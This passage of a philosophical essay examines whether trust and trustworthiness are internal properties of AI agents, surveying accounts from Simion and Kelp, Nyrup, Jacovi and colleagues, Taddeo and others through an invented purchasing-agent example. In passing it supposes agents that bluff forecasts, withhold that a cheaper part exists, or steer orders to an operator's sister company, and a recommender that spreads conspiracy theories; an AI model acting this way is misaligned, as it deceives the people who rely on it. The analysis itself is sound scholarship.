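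Hawley could answer that taking on a role brings further commitments, and that anything used to diagnose cancer ought to recognise simple tumours. Simion and Kelp reply that a particular product has a design plan but the general kind "cancer-diagnosing AI" has none, so the extra commitments have no source. This reply works only if all of an AI's commitments must come from somebody's design. But Hawley's list of commitments includes some that come from roles and outside circumstances. A hospital that gives the system the job of screening patients has arguably given it such a commitment, whatever the designers intended.

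Another objection concerns a self-driving car that never takes on any commitment, even to drive you to City Hall when you ask. It never breaks a commitment, yet it seems less trustworthy than a car that sets off and occasionally fails to arrive. The objection is probably right about cars. It is less obviously right about a purchasing agent that declines to give a forecast when its data are poor, because a supplier would value that caution.

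### Obligations that come from a function

Simion and Kelp propose that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. On their account, an AI's functions give it obligations to do certain tasks, and it is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its obligations to do that task. The closer it comes to this maximum, the more trustworthy it is. Calling an AI trustworthy outright means that it comes close enough, on enough tasks, for the purposes of the conversation.

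These functions come in two kinds. A thing has a *design function* if its designers intended it to do something, even if it never succeeds. It has an *etiological function* if things of its type did something beneficial in the past, and that benefit helps explain why such things still exist. Hearts have the etiological function of pumping blood, since pumping blood kept our ancestors alive. Knives have both kinds of function, because their makers intend them to cut and because people kept making knives that cut. A function brings norms for how a thing should work, so a heart that doesn't beat at a normal rate is malfunctioning.

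If the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority. People continue to build and use cancer-diagnosing AIs because such systems find tumours, so the badly designed one ought to find them too. Its tendency to miss simple tumours therefore makes it less trustworthy, even though it works exactly as designed. Simion and Kelp also use functions to explain the lists of desirable features in official guidelines for AI. For example, a system that scores creditworthiness plausibly ought to be explainable, since an applicant needs to know why the bank refused her mortgage. A diagnostic system may have no such obligation towards patients who couldn't follow the explanation.

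The strength of the disposition is the most internal part of this account, because two duplicates in similar conditions will find the same tumours equally often. The obligation is extrinsic, because it depends on designers' intentions and on history. Suppose a storage fault accidentally produced an exact copy of a working diagnostic AI's file. Nobody designed the copy, and no earlier success explains why it exists. It would have no functions and so no obligations, and the account implies that it isn't trustworthy, however many tumours it finds.

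Ordinary copies of a program share their designers and history, so the two copies of the purchasing agent, one under a supply contract and the other in an auction, have the same functions and the same obligations arising from those functions. The account relies on norms that come from the agent's past rather than its deployment, which makes it neither an internal view nor quite a norm-based one. A deployment might eventually add a function. If the manufacturer and firms like it kept using such agents because their forecasts helped suppliers to plan, giving accurate forecasts could become one of the agents' functions.

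Which tasks are relevant also depends partly on the practical interests of whoever calls something trustworthy. A physician's patients and the people with a stake in her hospital may have different tasks in mind, so they can disagree about whether she is a trustworthy physician even if they agree about what she does.

### Whether a function can oblige anything

The *Asian Journal of Philosophy* published a symposium on this proposal. Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, doubts that functions create obligations at all. He imagines a bioengineer creating a human being whose mind is set on navigating vehicles for her whole life. She survives because she is good at it. Her design and her history of success give her a function, but she has no obligation to navigate. Choi asks why the AI in a satellite navigation system should be any different.

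Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that functional norms apply only under certain conditions. A navigation system that nobody ever installs in a car hasn't violated any obligation. The norm requires only that it get people to their destinations when it is working normally in normal conditions. This clarification is reasonable, but it doesn't seem to answer Choi's example, because the engineered navigator may meet both conditions and still be free to stop.

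Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, offers a better defence of the account, although he criticises it on other grounds. The obligations are of the modest kind we have in mind when we say that a heart should pump blood. Choi's navigator has no more moral duty to navigate than a heart has to pump blood. But this defence makes the obligation very thin. An alarm clock also has functions and ought to ring on time in the same sense. If that is enough, a clock can be trustworthy, and most philosophers introduced the distinction between trust and reliance precisely to exclude clocks.

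Choi also argues that trustworthiness doesn't require obligations. Suppose device A has an obligation to navigate vehicles, while device B has no such obligation but is just as strongly disposed to navigate them. B seems at least as trustworthy as A, and perhaps more so, because it does this without having to. If A and B are also duplicates, the internal view likewise implies that B is at least as trustworthy as A. Hawley reaches the opposite verdict about the man in the desert.

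Kelp and Simion answer that on most theories of supererogation (doing more than duty requires), there is still some obligation in the background, though perhaps one that nobody has the right to enforce. They give the example of two nurseries with identical records, one of which gives the children a sticker at the end of each week. Parents might prefer that nursery, but it isn't more trustworthy. The example is convincing about small extras, but it doesn't quite fit device B, which does the whole job without having been given it. Still, it is hard to name anything good about B that "reliable" doesn't cover. If a stranger's car happened to pass your house every morning at eight, you could use it to tell the time, but the stranger wouldn't have wronged you if it didn't come one day.

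### Betrayal by a machine

Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, defends the goodwill account against Simion and Kelp. As Kelp and Simion report her argument, trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed, so their account has the awkward consequence that an AI could betray us. She would rather say that current AI systems are at best reliable, but that the whole network around a system can be trustworthy. That network includes the system's designers, the company that runs it and the relevant legal institutions. For the network to be trustworthy, the technology must be reliable and the people and organisations must be trustworthy.

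Kelp and Simion aren't sure that it is awkward to say an AI can betray people. In an example they borrow from Hawley, a colleague named John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may predict that he'll bring them tomorrow and be disappointed if he doesn't, but you have no right to feel betrayed, because no norm requires him to feed you. They suggest that being vulnerable to betrayal is just having a right to expect something. An AI's functions determine how it ought to work, so people have a right to expect things of it, and in that sense it can betray them.

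This explanation leaves out whom the expectation is addressed to. The owner of a new washing machine is entitled to expect it to wash clothes, and if it doesn't, she complains to the shop. She may feel that the manufacturer cheated her, but she couldn't seriously say that the machine did. Her entitlement is real, but it is a claim on people, which supports Song's view.

Kelp and Simion have a stronger argument against the network proposal. A network can treat a group of people unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every machine in it is reliable. Song's conditions would then imply that members of that group should trust the network. She could add a condition about justice, but then goodwill and reliability would no longer be enough to make a network trustworthy.

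Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, reach a conclusion much like Song's. They extend the word "trustworthy" to AI by analogy, and apply it to a network of relations in which people still have a fundamental role, not to the artefact alone. Such views make trustworthiness extrinsic to the agent. If a careful manufacturer and a careless one each run a copy of the same purchasing agent, a supplier may be right to call only the first arrangement trustworthy. But a supplier might also want to compare two agents that the same manufacturer runs, and the network doesn't help with that because it is the same for both.

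### A system that works well for somebody else

Carter's own objection concerns YouTube's recommender system, which chooses the videos to suggest. YouTube optimises the system to keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue. Carter cites research linking this optimisation to the system's tendency to recommend conspiracy theories. If the system's function is to keep people watching and it does this extremely well, Simion and Kelp seem committed to calling it maximally trustworthy.

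They could avoid this by counting only *representational* functions, where the system's job is to represent things accurately, as a diagnostic system does. But then they couldn't call AlphaCode trustworthy either, because its developer, DeepMind, optimised it to write useful programs, not to describe anything. Carter doubts that AlphaCode belongs in the same category as a source of conspiracy theories. So on this account, either too many systems count as trustworthy or too few do.

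Rune Nyrup raises the same difficulty about the recommender. More generally, a system can perform its function well and still harm the person who relies on it, as a slot machine does when it takes a gambler's money.

In reply, Kelp and Simion keep all the functions and accept that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories. They compare it to a gang member who can be counted on to kill when his boss orders it. The killing is abhorrent, but he is still trustworthy as a gang member.

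The comparison is apt, but people would normally call the gang member trustworthy from the gang's point of view. A viewer who wonders whether the recommender is trustworthy isn't asking whether YouTube can count on it. Simion and Kelp's theory can account for this, because it lets the speaker's interests help select the relevant tasks. When a viewer says "the recommender is trustworthy", the claim may be about recommending accurate videos, and so may be false.

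This lets the viewer deny that the recommender is trustworthy, but it is doubtful whether she can call it *untrustworthy*. In an earlier paper that Choi quotes, Kelp and Simion discuss Ann, who tends to buy her coffee at the same shop but has no obligation to. They conclude that the question of trustworthiness doesn't arise. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't arise for a recommender with no obligation to be accurate, just as it doesn't for Hawley's man in the desert. But the viewer thinks that it does arise, and that the system is failing her.

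### The norms that hold and the norms that should

Nyrup agrees that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, but he proposes a different source for those obligations. He thinks that an AI system takes part in social practices, such as medical diagnosis or lending, in which it has a role like one a human might have. Its obligations come from the norms that *should* govern that practice, which are roughly those that would best allow the practice to achieve its overall social function.

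The obligations of a role can differ both from what the agent's designers intended and from what anybody currently expects. Suppose the manufacturer's human buyers always used to phone a supplier when a forecast changed sharply. No contract mentioned these calls, and they ended when the purchasing agent replaced the buyers. Suppliers have since got used to having no warning. The agent's designers never thought of such calls, no firm bought the agent because it made them, and nobody now expects one. But if supplying and buying would go much better with a warning, then on Nyrup's view the agent plausibly ought to give one, and is less trustworthy if it doesn't.

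Kelp and Simion doubt that the remedy works for the recommender. If the social function of the practice is to recommend videos that people want to watch, the system may fulfil it perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Nyrup recognises that practices can have unjust ends, and suggests defining social practices as patterns of behaviour that let people coordinate for everyone's benefit or hold each other appropriately accountable. Kelp and Simion reply that recommending videos for profit might not be a social practice under this definition, and would then give the recommender no obligations.

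They also consider the view that moral norms apply to anything with a human-like role in a practice. This seems too broad, since the machines that replaced factory workers would then have moral obligations. They prefer to say that morality governs *our* use of the recommender. Its effects give people reason to change it or use it cautiously, but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

The word "should" in Nyrup's proposal could refer to the norms that people in a setting actually hold or to the norms that ought to hold. On the first reading, an outsider can find out by observation whether an agent is trustworthy, but the members of a cartel could truthfully call a purchasing agent trustworthy because it never fails to share its forecasts with them. On the second reading, the cartel members are mistaken, but nobody can establish that an agent is trustworthy without first deciding what would be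 a good way to run the practice. People who agree about everything the agent does may never agree about that.

Both readings are legitimate uses of the word. The cartel's members need a term for an agent that won't let them down, and the seller they are cheating needs one for an agent that deserves to be let into the auction. Trustworthiness is extrinsic on both readings by the duplicate test, because identical agents can work under different norms, and the norms that *ought* to govern two settings can also differ. An evaluator would have to find out which norms actually govern the setting on one reading, and which norms ought to govern it on the other.

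### Trustworthy relative to a contract

Computer scientists have proposed a definition of trustworthiness that avoids choosing among norms. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) build on Hawley's work and argue that all human trust in AI is trust that some contract will hold. A contract is any specification of behaviour that somebody cares about, such as "diagnose correctly" or "don't discriminate by race", and it includes the context of use. An AI model is trustworthy *to contract C* if it can maintain C. They insist that anyone discussing trust in an AI must make the contract explicit, and point out that each requirement in the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI could supply one.

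They show with an example why the contract needs to be specific. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers about equal numbers of people from two groups, and is right about 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Its overall accuracy is (80 + 20) ÷ 2 = 50%, no better than a coin toss, but someone who knows about the pattern can still rely on it for the first group. The model may therefore be trustworthy enough to the contract "be right about the first group", even though it isn't trustworthy to the contract "be right in general".

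Defining trustworthiness by what a model is *capable* of is a problem for agents, because an agent can be capable of maintaining a contract and still break it. No supplier would call a purchasing agent trustworthy if it could give honest forecasts but bluffed whenever bluffing helped it. *Trust in AI* (2022) avoids this problem by calling for a score that represents how likely the model is to succeed on the contract, given the available evidence of its behaviour. It adds that a model can score very well on one contract and badly on others, and that some contracts are underspecified before deployment.

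Once the contract and the context are fixed, this kind of trustworthiness is nearly internal. Two identical agents will be equally likely to keep the same contract in the same conditions, just as two copies of a program get the same average score against a fixed list of partners. But the setting determines which contract matters. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it suggests an obligation, which they assign to the developer, not to the model.

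In an invented case, the developer, operator and users of a purchasing agent want different things from it. A software company develops the agent, and the company's policy is that the agent should either choose the cheapest suitable part or tell the user that it hasn't. A manufacturer operates the agent and tells it to buy from a sister company where possible. Engineers in the factory ask it for parts and want the cheapest one that will do. Over 100 requests, the agent buys from the sister company 95 times. It chooses the cheapest suitable part 40 times, and in 30 of the other 60 cases it tells the engineer that a cheaper one exists.

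| Whose contract | What it requires | Requests on which the agent kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Choose the cheapest suitable part, or say that it isn't the cheapest | 70 of 100 |
| Operator (the manufacturer) | Buy from the sister company | 95 of 100 |
| User (an engineer) | Choose the cheapest suitable part | 40 of 100 |

The agent behaves the same way in every row. A single verdict on its behaviour requires ranking the contracts, and the accounts above would lead to different rankings.

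For Simion and Kelp, the developer's intentions determine the design function, but the etiological function overrides it. If manufacturers keep buying such agents because the agents steer orders to sister companies, this may become their function, and their obligations would then favor the operator. The account seems to favor whoever pays for an AI product in general, because products survive by satisfying those buyers. This is why the recommender came out so well.

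On Nyrup's view, the question is which norms should govern purchasing inside a firm. An employer may usually tell its staff where to buy, so an engineer who spends the firm's money has little claim to the cheapest part. She has a better claim not to be misled about it, because she may be budgeting around the price. This favours something like the developer's contract, but only because of what is at stake in a factory. If the user were a member of the public spending her own savings, the case for putting her contract first would be much stronger.

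The definition that Jacovi and colleagues propose lets the three parties see exactly what they disagree about, but it doesn't rank the contracts, so they still have to resolve the disagreement themselves. For many purposes that is better than using the word "trustworthy" alone, because each party could use it sincerely and mean something different.

### Whether the words apply to AI at all

Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, thinks all of these definitions start from a mistake. Drawing on work by Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, he argues from what trust is for. We depend on other people, who can let us down, and trusting them can lower that risk. If you tell a friend you are counting on her to keep your secret, for example, you give her an extra reason to keep it. This works only if she can respond to being trusted. In a summary for general readers, *Is it possible to trust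 Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, he points out that YouTube's algorithm won't give you better recommendations because you trust it, any more than trusting your car makes it less likely to break down. He concludes that we merely rely on such systems, and should direct our trust to the people who develop and use them.

Ordinary speech counts against Al's view. Viehoff (2023) observes that people readily say they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, or don't trust a robot vacuum cleaner to clean the flat properly. Kelp and Simion see this as a problem for any theory on which we don't really trust our cars. They also worry that patients who don't trust a diagnostic AI won't rely on it, even where it outperforms doctors. But people also talk of trusting a rope, and few philosophers think this settles much. Al can accept that the feeling is real but deny that, when directed at a machine,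 it serves the same function for us as trust between people.

Al has more difficulty keeping his requirement from excluding too much, since we also trust hospitals and dogs. He answers that both can respond to trust. A dog reacts to its owner's trust, and a hospital's staff can be moved by their patients' trust. If the staff were indifferent to it, Al says, the hospital wouldn't be trustworthy even if its care were perfect. That standard is demanding, since many patients would call a hospital with perfect care trustworthy without asking anything more.

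Al limits his conclusion to what he calls narrow AI systems, such as route planners and recommenders. An agent built on a language model is a harder case. Suppose a supplier's agent writes to the purchasing agent that the supplier is about to hire forty people because of the purchasing agent's forecast. The purchasing agent might then recheck figures that it would otherwise have confirmed immediately. Perhaps this is only another input changing an output. But if Al requires that being counted on changes what the trustee does, and in the right direction, then an agent could meet the requirement. Whether a given agent does depends on its dispositions, which its duplicates would share. Al's reason for not calling today's simpler systems "trustworthy" is therefore consistent with the internal view, because it is that they lack something internal.

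## Whether trusting is only an attitude of the agent that trusts

An AI agent can also be the one that trusts. When a supplier reports that the parts have left its warehouse, the purchasing agent has to decide whether to accept the report or ask for the tracking record.

Trusting looks like the easiest case for the internal view. A firm can trust a supplier that is cheating it, or even one that a fraudster has invented. If trust doesn't require the partner to be honest or even to exist, it's hard to see why a definition should mention anything beyond the trustor's own state. If a brain in a vat could intend to dance with other people, as Searle's account allows, it could presumably trust them too.

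### Trust as a goal and some beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, describe trust as a mental state that only an agent with goals and beliefs can have. The trustor must want something that the trustee's action would bring about. She must also believe that the trustee can take this action, that he intends to and won't change his mind, and that she needs him or is at least better off relying on him.

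Castelfranchi and Falcone are arguing against the economist Oliver Williamson, who thought that calling a decision to accept a risk "trust" adds nothing to the description. They concede that he would be right if trust were only an estimate of probability. But an anxious father who wonders about the young man walking his daughter home asks about the young man's character and upbringing rather than for a percentage, because any estimate is based on such facts.

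Their account still yields a number. The degree of trust is a product of how certain the trustor is of several things, which they assume to be independent:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

where willingness is itself the certainty that the trustee intends to act multiplied by the certainty that he will persist. Suppose the purchasing agent is 0.9 certain that supplier A is able to deliver and 0.9 certain that it is willing, but only 0.6 certain that the roads will be open. Its degree of trust is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.49. With supplier B the roads are fine (0.9) and so is its ability (0.9), but its willingness is doubtful (0.6), which gives the same total. The sensible precautions are quite different, since A needs another route and B needs a better reason to deliver. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that a trustor may accept one of these risks and refuse the other,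 and may refuse any risk whose possible damage is too great, however unlikely it is.

A programmer could store these certainties, a goal and a damage limit in an ordinary database. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, translate the account into formal logic, and planned to implement it in programming languages that have beliefs and goals as basic constructs. In their version, agent *i* trusts agent *j* to do an action for the sake of a goal if and only if:

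- *i* prefers futures in which the goal comes true;
- *i* believes that *j* can do the action;
- *i* believes that the action will achieve the goal;
- *i* believes that *j* prefers to do it now.

They call this occurrent trust. Dispositional trust requires only a possible goal and beliefs about what *j* would do in the right conditions, so a firm can trust a courier even when it has nothing to send.

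Every clause of the definition is about what *i* prefers or believes, so *i* can trust *j* even if *j* is unable, unwilling or not real. The definition is as purely internal as any offered for the four words.

But the beliefs are about somebody. Suppose two manufacturers run copies of the purchasing agent, and each copy's memory contains the entry "Supplier 17 ships on time". Supplier 17 is a foundry in Turin for one firm and a plastics company in Leeds for the other. The copies are internally identical, yet one trusts the foundry and the other has never dealt with it. Lewis's example of thinking of Vienna has the same structure. A defender of the internal view can reply, and it seems right, that the copies share a state of trusting and differ only in whom they trust. But trusting the foundry is still an extrinsic property, and a supplier usually wants to know whether the agent trusts *it*.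 Castelfranchi and Falcone's earlier paper, *Principles of trust for MAS*, defines trust as a mental state and also as a social attitude and relation.

In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) adapt the model to an AI deciding when to rely on people. An AI can't observe a person's competence or willingness directly, so the researchers looked for behaviour that might indicate ability, benevolence and integrity. They had 54 participants collect products with simple artificial agents in a simulated supermarket. Signs of all three qualities were informative, but participants' trustworthiness depended mainly on their strategy and on what they stood to gain or lose. The researchers call the AI's belief "artificial trust" and accept that it differs from human trust.

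### Trust as a way of dealing with someone

Taddeo (2010), in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, objects that accounts like these look only at the trustor's beliefs and so leave out the effects of trust. She also assumes that artificial agents have no mental states, which rules out beliefs in any rich sense. Her agents are purely rational. Each one divides the number of times a potential trustee has succeeded at a similar task by the number of attempts, then compares the result with a threshold. The threshold has to be high enough that delegating is a better choice than doing the job alone.

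This is easier to program than Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, because it needs only a log of past results and a threshold to compare them with. If a supplier has delivered on time in 188 of 200 cases, its score is 94%, and an agent with a threshold of 90% will delegate to it without supervising. The agent needs a separate score for each kind of task. Agents with no record of each other, like Robinson Crusoe and Friday when they met, can still deal with each other, but they begin without trust.

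Taddeo then defines trust as a property of a relation. If agent A buys a good *g* from agent B, the relation is one of purchasing, which she writes as P(A, B, *g*). Trust is a property T of that relation, written T(P(A, B, *g*)), and it lets A achieve its goal with less effort. In another of her examples, Alice tells Bob that the grocery store down the road is closed. Bob trusts her, so he looks for another shop without walking over to check. Here the relation is Alice's telling Bob, and his trust is a property of that relation.

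On this definition trust is extrinsic, because it is a property of a relation, and a relation requires a partner. An agent that orders parts from an invented company isn't buying from anyone, so it can't be buying trustingly. Taddeo also requires the trustee to be trustworthy, which depends on its actual record. Suppose a hacker edits the log so that a supplier that delivers on time half the time appears to do so 94% of the time. The purchasing agent stops supervising it and loses money. Most people would say that the agent trusted the wrong supplier, but on a strict reading of Taddeo it didn't trust that supplier at all. This consequence is awkward, because con men do win their victims' trust.

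She could answer that her model is for rational agents with accurate records, for whom this gap never occurs. That restriction is fair when designing a system, but a definition of trust with the same restriction leaves out the cases that best support the internal view. Her observation about effort holds up better, since it suggests a way to detect trust without asking what the trustor believes.

### Betrayal, interests and unfamiliar tasks

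Many philosophers would say that both kinds of program merely rely on their suppliers. For Annette Baier, as summarized in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023), trust adds to reliance the assumption that the people we rely on have goodwill towards us, or at least don't wish us harm. Richard Holton adds that a trustor is ready to feel betrayed if the trustee lets her down. Russell Hardin instead holds, roughly, that I trust you if I expect you to look after my interests because it is in your own interest to do so.

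These accounts don't make trust relational, even though goodwill and interests belong to the trustee, because the trustor only has to make an assumption about them, which may be false. Suppose a supplier could make £20,000 by cheating the manufacturer once, but expects to make £40,000 from the manufacturer's future orders. The purchasing agent works this out and trusts the supplier for Hardin's reason. If the supplier's owners then secretly decide to close the business next month, the supplier no longer has an interest in being honest. The agent doesn't know this, so it trusts the supplier exactly as before, but is now mistaken to do so.

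Holton's condition is harder to transfer to software. If betrayal has to be felt, an AI agent can trust only if it has feelings. A functionalist might look for a state that plays the same role as the feeling. Suppose one supplier misses a delivery because its factory flooded, and another because it sold the parts to a higher bidder. The manufacturer loses the same amount each time. Taddeo's calculator records one failure for each and treats them alike. Another agent might excuse the flood but demand an explanation for the resale, and refuse to deal with that supplier until it made amends. This agent has something that resembles a readiness to feel betrayed, and a duplicate of the agent would have it too.

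Norms are involved here, because the agent treats the resale as a breach of something the supplier owed. But it could react that way even if it had misread the contract and the supplier owed it nothing. The contract determines whether the agent's complaint is justified, but not whether the agent trusted the supplier.

Accounts of trust also differ on whether it always involves a specific task. The models of Taddeo and of Castelfranchi and Falcone always specify one, so they treat trust as a relation with at least the usual three places, for trustor, trustee and task. (*Trust Theory*, a later book by Castelfranchi and Falcone, describes a five-part relation.) Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton argue that the basic form has two places, A trusts B, and that trusting someone to do a particular thing derives from it. We say that we trust a friend much as we say that we love one, without listing tasks.

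Two-place and three-place trust lead to different behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a supplier with a perfect delivery record asks for access to the manufacturer's stock figures to plan ahead. An agent with only three-place trust would have no relevant record to go on and would have to build trust from nothing, whereas an agent with two-place trust would extend its existing confidence in the supplier to the new request. People do this constantly, and partnerships would grow slowly if they didn't, but patient swindlers also rely on it. A firm would probably prefer its purchasing agent to have three-place trust.

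We can say that A trusts B, or that A trusts B to do something, but the two or three places in this relation don't settle whether trusting is internal to A. "Fears" also has two places, and a child can fear a ghost even though no ghost exists.

### Trust as checking less often

Castelfranchi and Falcone define trust by states that are hard to find in a large language model. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) find these states hard to identify in people too. They also reject the usual alternative in game theory, measuring trust by how much someone cooperates, because it confuses trust with one of its effects. They propose that trusting a partner means checking less often on what it is doing.

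The model uses repeated games between two players. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 per round and mutual defection gives 0, while the payoffs for exploiting and for being exploited vary from game to game. A player must incur a monitoring cost, ε, to learn whether its partner cooperated. A player using Tit-for-Tat incurs this cost every round because it copies its partner's previous move, while players who always cooperate or always defect never incur it.

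Trust-based Cooperation begins like Tit-for-Tat. Once it has observed its partner cooperate more often than defect by a threshold, θ, it always cooperates and checks its partner's move with only probability *p* in each round. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to Tit-for-Tat for the rest of the game. Perret and colleagues also include a strategy that exploits this one by cooperating until it has won its partner's trust and then always defecting.

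In the main runs, θ is 3, *p* is 0.25 and a game lasts 50 rounds on average. If ε is 0.25, Tit-for-Tat spends 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 on monitoring a faithful partner, because it checks every round. Trust-based Cooperation checks the first three rounds and then about a quarter of the other 47, so it spends about 3 × 0.25 + 47 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 3.7. But checking less often lets an exploiter defect about four times before a check catches it, or about 21 times if *p* falls to 0.04.

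Perret and colleagues then simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy those with higher payoffs. Trust-based Cooperation does well in all the games they study, even when exploiters are present. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, making it available always increases cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, it makes little difference, because players who always cooperate soon take over, and monitoring never reduces their payoffs.

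This changes if players sometimes make the wrong move by accident. A single slip makes two Tit-for-Tat players retaliate against each other, whereas a trusting player often misses the slip because it wasn't checking. Trust then increases cooperation in the Stag Hunt as well, and its benefit in the Prisoner's Dilemma is greatest when players err in about 2 or 3% of moves. More trust isn't always better, since cutting *p* from 0.25 to 0.04 raises cooperation in the milder games but lowers it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model also assumes that a player who has lost trust can never regain it, which is harsher than most business relationships.

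Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, apply the definition to people who use AI and the developers who supply it. Developers choose between safe systems, which cost more to make, and unsafe ones, for which they may pay a penalty. The model settles into one of three long-run patterns: nobody adopts and developers supply unsafe systems, everybody adopts unsafe systems, or everybody adopts safe ones. The last is stable only if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. In simulations where users and developers learn by trial and error, enough users keep checking occasionally to hold developers to safe systems while checks are cheap, even with a penalty below that cost. When a check costs half as much as a safe system is worth to the user, trust-based users die out and developers turn to unsafe systems. (If the learners experiment more, 56% of developers still supply safe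 ones at that price.)

One of the users' strategies doesn't fit the definition. After three unsafe results in a row, a user with this strategy stops adopting the system and from then on checks only occasionally. He monitors less because he *distrusts* the developer, just as someone who has given up on a builder no longer inspects the builder's work. Reduced monitoring is therefore a sign of trust only if the person still relies on the partner.

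Perret and colleagues don't count a player who always cooperates as trusting, even though it relies on its partner and never monitors, because its cooperation doesn't depend on what the partner has done. In round 40 such a player may behave exactly like one that trusts, but the two differ in how they got there and in how they are disposed to respond if they learn of a defection. So although the measure doesn't refer to internal states, the strategies it counts are rules that a duplicate of the player would share.

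### What language models do when they have to trust

Economists have long measured trust with the trust game. An investor receives some money and decides how much to send to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. An investor who sends £5, which the experimenter triples to £15, gains if the trustee returns more than £5 and loses if the trustee returns less.

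In 2024 Xie and colleagues had language models play trust games and compared their choices with people's. Chu and Huang (2026) report in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* that the models' choices were biased by who the partner was. The amount a player sends is not a pure measure of trust even in humans, since a generous investor might send £5 while expecting nothing back. The trust game is also likely to be in the models' training data, so a model that sends what a person would send may be trusting the trustee or giving the usual human answer. A close match with people would fit either explanation, and human-like bias may even be evidence for imitation. Sun and colleagues, whom Chu and Huang also cite, found such a bias in models acting as judges. Like human judges, the models put more trust in a text labelled as written by a human than in the same text labelled as written by AI.

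Questionnaires are also hard to interpret. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) notes that social scientists disagree about whether people's explicit statements of trust agree with less direct measures.

Chu and Huang judged models against calculated best choices instead of comparing them with people. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate, check, help or take over. They specified the partner's performance and all the costs in each scenario, so they could calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost, including its effect on later decisions. Of the seven models they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios (96.9%), while the weakest model did so in 56.5%.

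The models also received 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner or in how that evidence arose. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in every pair, but both choices were the best ones in only 31 pairs. In one pair that involved picking a contract, the basic contract was best after the partner had succeeded, and a contract that paid for performance was best after it had failed. Sonnet and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the performance contract after success and a still more protective one after failure. Both models were right to choose more protection after failure, but they chose too much in both cases.

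Some models also bought tests of their partner's work when the best first move was to skip them. Of the 32 scenarios where this was so, Gemini bought a test in 26 and Sonnet in 29. In one case, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and had an expected saving of 0.046. If trust is reduced monitoring, these models trust too little. But a model might equally check because it misjudges the value of information, whatever its attitude to its partner. Of the 108 unnecessary tests that the models bought, 61 couldn't have lowered later costs at all.

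In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities that the evidence supported, which corrected some mistakes and introduced others. A model can therefore have the right probabilities for its partner and still rely on the partner too much or too little. This makes it hard to infer a model's beliefs from its choices, as Castelfranchi and Falcone would expect, since they distinguish trust from the decision to delegate.

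These experiments test how well the models' behaviour tracks evidence and costs. Imitation is a less likely explanation here than in the trust game, because human answers to these invented scenarios would not generally minimise costs. Whether the models have an attitude of trust depends on whether some stable state guides their choices across many tasks, and a list of correct and incorrect choices doesn't by itself show that.

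### An agent that isn't allowed to check

Suppose a purchasing agent accepts deliveries unchecked because the supplier has served it well for a year. Another copy of the agent, new to the same supplier, accepts deliveries unchecked because its operator forbids checks. Both make zero checks, yet it seems clear that only the first trusts the supplier.

If the operator's ban is in the second copy's prompt, the copies differ in prompt and memory. They aren't duplicates, so the internal view can easily explain why only one trusts the supplier.

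In a proper duplicate test, the ban on inspections has to be outside the agent. Suppose two copies have the same prompt and memory, and neither has dealt with the supplier before. Each asks its firm's inspection office to open every crate. One office agrees, while the other has orders from management to refuse all such requests and doesn't reply. One firm now checks every delivery and the other checks none, but the copies are equally wary.

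| Agent that accepts deliveries unchecked | What it would do if checks were available | Does it trust the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Has a year of good deliveries on record | Skip nearly all of them | Yes |
| Is new to the supplier, and its prompt forbids checks | Check every delivery, if the prompt allowed it | No |
| Is new to the supplier, and the inspection office ignores its requests | Check every delivery | No |
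| Accepts whatever arrives from anyone | Skip all of them, even after bad deliveries | Not in Perret and colleagues' sense |

Perret and colleagues can deal with the ignored requests, because they speak of *choosing* not to monitor and propose experiments in which each participant can pay for a check. The copy that can't do so has made no such choice. But to find out whether an agent chose not to check, and whether it did so because of the partner's record, we have to ask what led it to act as it did, and the answer again refers to its states and dispositions.

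A ban on checks may also have no effect on trust. If both copies have had the year of good deliveries, neither will contact the inspection office, so the copy at the second firm never learns that its office would have refused. Both trust the supplier. The second firm's ban affects what an observer can conclude from the absence of checks, since nobody there could have made one, but it doesn't affect the agent's attitude.

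But the operator's reasons may matter to the supplier. Management may have banned checks because it had inspected the supplier's factory and was satisfied. If the supplier then notices that nobody opens its crates, it can rightly say that the manufacturer trusts it, even though the manufacturer's purchasing agent would open every crate if allowed.

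## Whether one social relation can be realized in many ways, and what follows

A manufacturer, its purchasing agent and its warehouse manager may all trust the same supplier, although the facts that constitute their trust have little in common. The manager remembers past deliveries, the agent has a log, and the manufacturer has a policy. The lack of a single mechanism in every party that trusts or cooperates is a weaker objection to treating trust and cooperation as internal properties than it seems. The objection resembles an argument that philosophers have made about the mind since the 1960s.

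### Pain, money and jade

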